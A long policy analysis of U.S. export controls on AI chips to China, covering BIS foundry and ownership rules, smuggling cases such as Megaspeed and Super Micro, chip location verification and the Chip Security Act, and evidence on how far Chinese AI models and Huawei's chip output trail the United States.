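Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order chips just under the limit and have another company combine several in one package. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining a customer's design files, and even with the files, foundries could struggle to work out how fast a chip would be.

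The 2025 rule presumes that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer is a data center chip under 3A090.a when a foundry or packaging company exports it. The presumption covers many chips for phones and cars, so BIS gave manufacturers three ways to rebut it.

The first depends on the designer. BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and a foundry may use the performance figures they provide. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or in countries that BIS considers low-risk can be "authorized" if they have no Chinese parent and give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter, along with a description of the chips and the quantity sold. It must also look into warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination.

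A foundry can also rebut the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Under the last method, one of 24 approved packaging companies makes the attestation, and the same limits apply.

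The foundry can calculate the transistor count itself instead of trusting the designer's figure. It multiplies the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 90 million, a piece of 300 square millimeters counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these pieces in one package count as 54 billion, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by splitting the design between them.

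BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more license applications a year. At first the presumption triggered a worldwide license requirement, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created for 3A090.a chips. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the presumption mattered mainly for exports that already needed a license, such as those to China or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

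BIS has vetted designers slowly. Under the original rule, designers had to apply for approval to keep authorized status after April 13, 2026, and applying preserved that status for only 180 days. Days before the deadline, BIS moved it to December 31, partly, it said, to give itself more time to process applications (BIS, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

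### The November 2026 revision

Under the November 2026 rule, which also restricts rented computing power, a chip designer can no longer use the two methods based on transistor counts if it or its ultimate parent company is in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Such a designer can use only the method based on its own status, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

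The change targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia and order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries, splitting the designs so that each chip stays under the limit. A foundry can count the transistors in a package but cannot tell how many packages the buyer will later link together, so it makes sense to ask who the designer is.

The 2025 rule also burdens law-abiding chip designers. A start-up in Singapore with a modest 16-nanometer chip, for example, now has to win approval from a committee of U.S. officials, or its foundry has to treat the chip as a data center processor. A designer with a Chinese parent company is not even eligible for approval. As 이 notes, the withdrawn methods had mainly served small designers without approved status. South Korea's industry fears losing their orders, since Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 approved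 packagers. Taiwanese analysts were less worried, expecting some short-term uncertainty but little real harm to TSMC or the packaging company ASE, according to SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*.

Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its regulations with the U.S. foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). The change would give Taiwan its own legal grounds to stop a shipment.

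### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS applied the direct product rules to people who use Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, use, service or otherwise deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. BIS warned that this prohibition might cover any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, and said it presumed the prohibition applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

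A Chinese AI chip was probably designed with U.S. software or made in a factory with U.S.-derived equipment, so it is probably subject to the EAR even if it has never left China. Huawei needs a license for such chips, and if no license exists, the chip is the product of a violation. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a prospective user should ask the supplier about the authorizations for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory and for sending the finished chip back. BIS said it would not punish people who obtain a chip only to analyze or test it.

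BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated U.S. export controls, but soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry called the guidance discriminatory and said that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law.

The guidance has little force inside China, where BIS cannot investigate and few customers would expect a U.S. license to exist. It matters more to a cloud company in Malaysia or the Persian Gulf choosing between Huawei and Nvidia, because the company risks losing access to American chips if it buys Huawei's Ascend chips.

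### Companies owned by listed companies

BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Its 50 percent test counted both direct and indirect ownership. The rule applied to owners on the Entity List, companies on a separate list of military end users, and certain people under financial sanctions. The Treasury had long used the same threshold for its sanctions.

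The rule added listed companies' holdings together, so a supplier was covered if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a license. This was a heavy burden for companies trading with China, where ownership records can be hard to obtain.

The rule also became part of a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would restrict Nexperia too. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing poor management. According to court documents, U.S. officials had told the Dutch government months earlier that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. The Dutch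 government denied that it had acted at the request of the United States. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages.

On October 9 China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The controls closely resembled the American rules. A foreign product would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, or if its maker had used certain Chinese technology. China also adopted its own 50 percent ownership test.

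China then agreed to suspend its October measures in exchange for the United States pausing the Affiliates Rule for one year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS had justified the rule by the risk that listed companies would buy through affiliates, and the deal did not reduce that risk. It did relieve manufacturers that depended on Chinese rare earths, which was probably the more urgent concern.

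When BIS extended the pause to January 10, 2027, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. organizations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on companies on its unreliable entity list. China introduced those controls and bans during the tariff dispute of April 2025, not in response to the chip controls. If BIS does not extend the pause again, exporters will have to apply the ownership test from January.

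## Smuggling, enforcement and chip location checks

BIS can refuse to license a sale to Shanghai, but it has much less control over a chip after an exporter ships it to Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. Diversion of AI chips to forbidden buyers or uses usually begins with a sale that looks ordinary.

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many others go first to distributors or to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. A few large distributors supply small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. At any of these steps, a buyer may act for someone else, name a false end user or resell the hardware to a customer in China.

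Under the current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips only if they knew or had reason to know of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are also liable under the EAR, and BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an arrest and often an extradition. Investigators who want a foreign company's sales records generally need help from its government.

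### How many chips?

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on public evidence such as news reports about smuggling networks, so their estimate depends heavily on judgment.

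A month later, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals.

The two estimates are roughly compatible. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s sold for about $300,000 on the unofficial Chinese market, or $37,500 per chip. At that price $1 billion buys about 27,000 chips, and a year at the same rate comes to about 107,000. The actual count could be lower because newer chips cost more, or higher because the newspaper gave only a minimum. Both estimates rest partly on what people in the trade told reporters, so they are not fully independent.

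Criminal cases give figures only for individual schemes that investigators have found. The largest involves servers worth $2.5 billion, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). At $37,500 per chip, that would be about 67,000 chips, nearly half of the think tank's median for 2024. If prosecutors prove their case, the bottom of the range will look much too low.

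Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that Chinese universities under U.S. restrictions had obtained Nvidia hardware. Such records from the buyers' side are good evidence that some chips get past the controls, but they do little to show how many do in total.

### Prosecutions and penalties

The clearest result so far came in December 2025, when the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty for their part in a smuggling scheme. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China.

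Other governments have brought cases under their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. Singapore doesn't enforce unilateral U.S. export controls, but lying to a supplier can be a crime there.

The $2.5 billion case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee. On December 8 they announced a new version of the indictment, which added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national, alongside two of the original defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

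Prosecutors say that Shao used companies he owned to hide the servers' real customers, and that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. They also say that some customers had ties to the Chinese military. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the group allegedly used replica servers to pass U.S. inspections after the real ones had left for China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

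The largest penalties of the period involved chipmaking machines and chip design software rather than smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes the machines, agreed to pay $252 million. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales connected with a Chinese military university. Both companies have offices, records and money in the United States, so they are much easier to punish than a foreign reseller that may close as soon as investigators contact it.

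### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. U.S. authorities began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 they checked the company in person with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

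Megaspeed imported $787 million of chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to Bloomberg findings cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figure doesn't show that any of those chips went on to China, but it does suggest that a chip designer's refusal to sell has limited effect when other companies hold stock.

The most specific public allegation is in the December indictment, in which prosecutors say Shao's companies concealed that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and has denied wrongdoing.

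### Jensen Huang's testimony

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the U.S. Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia had long denied this. Huang said the smuggling happened after computer makers had built the chips into servers and sold them. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

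Huang said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. It is unclear when he learned of the problem. NPR reported that he first knew of the U.S. investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he first became aware of possible diversion in 2025. Both can be true if he heard about the investigation before he took the suspicion seriously, but that would leave open why Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025.

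Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and investors about chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court or agency has made such a finding. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang testified that he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that he did not think he had shared sensitive company information with her.

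The hearing showed that Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smuggling happens, but it left open how much there is and whether Nvidia ignored warning signs that would make it liable. Huang said Nvidia was still looking into companies linked to Megaspeed and was learning about some of them from the press.

### What BIS can inspect

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 and roughly 600 employees, who handle licensing and enforcement for all dual-use products. About a dozen of its export control officers work abroad. In 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected diversion takes place.

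In the early 2020s, BIS carried out between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks abroad each year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. U.S. goods exports are worth more than $2 trillion a year. Inspections in China also require the Chinese government's cooperation, which it has often been slow to give.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, less than a fifth of the alleged value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think even that budget would not close the gap, partly because BIS relies on outdated technology.

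BIS has tried to reduce the need for inspections by requiring licenses earlier, for example with its November 2026 license requirement for five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. But license applications rely on the buyer's declarations, which someone still has to check.

### How a response time limits distance

One proposed remedy is to have chips help prove where they are. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took.

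No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and come back, the response time sets an upper limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia just across the strait from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore contacts one of them and gets an answer in 4 milliseconds. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers away. China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or anywhere farther north in China.

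The chip in this example is probably much closer than the 600-kilometer limit, because signals in ordinary optical fiber cover only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its answer.

A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, about the distance from Singapore to Beijing. It could be in Beijing, or in Johor on a congested network. A slow reply can justify an inspection, but it isn't evidence of smuggling.

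Engineers have built a basic version of the location check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost less than $1 million, and that running a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is about half a percent of the licensed China sales that Nvidia reported for a single quarter of 2026.

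### What location checks miss

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to mislead such a system. An operator can delay the chip's replies, which hides where the chip is but can't make it seem closer. This helps a smuggler only if the authorities tolerate slow replies. An operator can also use fast private cables to make a distant chip appear nearby.

The second trick works only against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. If the system assumes that data covers 100 kilometers per millisecond, because most routes wind, a 20-millisecond reply would place the chip within 1,000 kilometers. On a straight private fiber line, the chip could be 2,000 kilometers away. A system that uses the speed of light avoids this mistake but needs landmark servers close to the chips to set a useful limit on their distance.

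The method also fails if someone takes control of a landmark server or copies a chip's secret key. It works only for chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so it can't track a shipment in transit or find servers stored in a warehouse. It would not have located the boxed servers that Megaspeed reportedly refused to open, although a chip that never comes online after its delivery date would be a warning sign.

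It would, however, have been useful against the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy whose label might fool a visitor can't sign a random number with the real chip's key.

Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip. A customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

### Other ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year. They rate three as highly effective: on-site inspections, location checks based on response time, and random return requests. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on trials.

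Under a random return request, BIS would pick chips by serial number and tell their owner to send them to a U.S. embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard for the owner to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Data centers already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study of A100s and H100s), so removing a few more should not disrupt them much.

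A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a buyer has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, the chance that 30 random checks find no chips missing is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If only one chip in a hundred is gone, that chance rises to about 74 percent. BIS would also need embassy staff who can tell a real chip from a copy and a registry of who owns each chip, which does not exist.

Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate live video. Checking shipping documents is cheaper still, but it works mainly against careless smugglers, because documents can be false. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining methods. Response-time checks would run continuously, video checks would follow up on odd results, and inspectors would visit only the riskiest sites. Exporters and private auditors would do most of the work, since BIS lacks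 the staff. BIS would first have to set up a system to accredit the auditors.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built its own location check. Huang told the Senate that the company had "developed and deployed" software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald reported that it would appear first on Blackwell chips.

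The software is optional, and Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. It can help an honest data center owner find missing equipment, but it can't do much about smugglers, who have no reason to turn it on.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

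Under the act, the department could require chips to report their location, but it could also settle for inspections or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text refers to "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is good, especially given the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case. The wording would still let the department order surprise inspections.

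The act gained momentum after the Megaspeed revelations. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The text contains the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The MATCH Act would push U.S. allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported the same day that the House could vote on the bill within days.

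### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the claim, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Huang has since testified that Nvidia has deployed location software, which makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for Nvidia's newest chips. Nobody has yet tested such a system at scale against people trying to defeat it.

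A second worry is security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied it and argued that building "kill switches" into chips would help hackers. Supporters of location checks can answer that a signed reply doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or let anyone turn it off. Avellar and Grunewald also classify the access the method requires as "not invasive." But a foreign customer can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else, so the customer has to trust Nvidia and the U.S. government.

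The security objection is stronger against more ambitious designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms, including some that would count a chip's calculations and stop it when a licensed allowance ran out. One design would spread 10,000 control circuits of 40,000 transistors each across the chip, using about half a percent of an H100's transistors. No working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A chip with such circuits would have a kill switch, and anyone who stole the licensing keys might be able to use it.

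The industry also fears losing sales to competitors whose chips don't report their location. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill for the industry's sake. Three technology companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, disagreed, telling congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the act.

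Their argument is still plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the U.S. government mainly worries that chips will be sent on to China. If BIS could confirm that chips had stayed put, it would have less reason to refuse or delay a license. The argument is less convincing for China itself, where the government already discourages companies from buying American chips and has accused Nvidia of tracking them.

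## What the chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Inspections and location checks are worth doing only if the chip controls achieve something. Supporters have given at least three aims for the controls, and judging whether each has been met takes different evidence.

The chip controls have three aims. One is to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. Another is to slow Chinese companies in training the most capable models, which outsiders can judge by how far those models trail American ones. The third is to keep a large lead in total compute, which matters even if Chinese models are nearly as good, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and try more experiments. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former U.S. official, combines the last two aims, describing the goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models "at scale". In June 2026, McGuire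 told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that a big lead also gives the United States time to work out how to regulate AI at home.

The military aim is the hardest to judge, and probably the hardest to achieve. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). An army that wants to use an existing Chinese model therefore needs far fewer chips than smugglers already bring in. The controls can still help by making the available models weaker. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, did much worse on hacking tests than the newest leading models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But UK AISI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been catching up in hacking during the year,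 according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). These were tests of commercial models, and there is little public evidence about what the Chinese military uses.

### Shares of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 percent. The Chinese share had fallen over time.

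That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Counting the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself.

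China also seems to have fewer very large data centers, which matter most for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These comparisons may miss some Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them. Even if China had twice the estimated 10 percent, the United States would have more than three times as much.

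### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured by TPP, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute. At the top of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, the figure is 6 percent.

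Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. McGuire noticed that it would also have a lower TPP than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. The 950 contains two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, while the two in the 910C are about 665 square millimeters each. A larger piece is more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller ones because it now depends more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. TSMC reportedly made many of the pieces for the 910C. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

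High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that China can probably make, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

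Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This calculation omits the chips with slower memory, so it may underestimate Huawei's output. But even all 990,000 of this year's chips that need no foreign memory, counted as half an H100 each, would equal only about 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well such a large system works.

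Epoch AI calculates that by 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia makes now. The controls could therefore preserve a large American lead and still leave China with enough compute to do most of what American companies can do today.

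### How far behind are the models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from about one to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

CAISI (2026), the U.S. government's center for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only about two months behind. It scored 97 percent on one mathematics test, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but both scores were too near the maximum to show much difference between the models. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, so this result is probably a better guide to general ability.

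The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed the gap holding steady, while CAISI found it widening. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that of Epoch AI, which is outside the government and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Kimi K3 put these estimates in doubt. U.S. AI leaders and officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the analyst scaling01, compared the model with earlier American ones on two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, more than half of which consists of agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch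 AI's index, which adjusts for how hard each test is, though its score there was preliminary.

Both figures measure the time since an American model first reached the same score. The analyst also projected that Moonshot would need between eight and nine months to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, if past trends continue. American companies had stronger models that they had not released, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead.

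Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index had reported 2.7 percent in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures come from different scales, and a small percentage can represent several months of progress. Later in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the top American model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

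The gap seems to have narrowed between 2023 and mid-2026, though by less than the headlines suggested. It may now be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### What Chinese developers say and do

McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness to its customers, although it might do so to influence American or Chinese policy.

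DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that most of the text its models produced for users still came from Western hardware.

Software is part of the problem. Programmers have built most AI tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use Chinese ones at extra cost. H200 prices have also risen sharply on the unofficial Chinese market, which suggests a shortage of chips, though a worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the increase.

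### The case that the controls work

McGuire argues that computing power is the only important part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead. China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Since the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, a country that can't get enough good chips should fall further behind.

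McGuire attributes Huawei's weak output largely to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which keep SMIC on older processes. He calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's later, more detailed estimate for 2026 is close to his.

McGuire also opposed selling the H200 to China in his essay. He warned that selling three million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, mainly because the Chinese government restricted imports. McGuire had called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That explanation looks less plausible now that the United States has offered better chips and China has still kept most of them out.

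### The case that they backfired

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening, and that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient technology. They also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch among many companies' models, where Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

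There is good evidence that Huawei's AI chips are replacing Nvidia's in China. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's sales after the H20 restrictions.

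The controls could help Huawei in the long run. Nvidia improved its software partly because demanding customers kept finding problems with it. Chinese AI companies will find the problems in Huawei's software if the controls push them onto its Ascend chips, and many may be willing to share details of their models with Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this process is in its early stages.

### What would have happened without the controls?

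Huawei released CANN, its software for programming AI chips, in 2018, four years before the chip controls, so it was already trying to compete with Nvidia. Beijing has also kept steering companies toward Chinese chips even when American ones were available. The controls probably sped up a shift to Chinese chips that had already begun and would continue if the controls were lifted.

The argument from efficiency has a similar weakness, because AI developers everywhere keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a company that reaches a level eight months after the leader needs between a half and a fifteenth as much compute as the leader did. Chinese companies can therefore stay within months of the leaders with far fewer chips, so a narrow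 gap does not by itself show that the controls failed.

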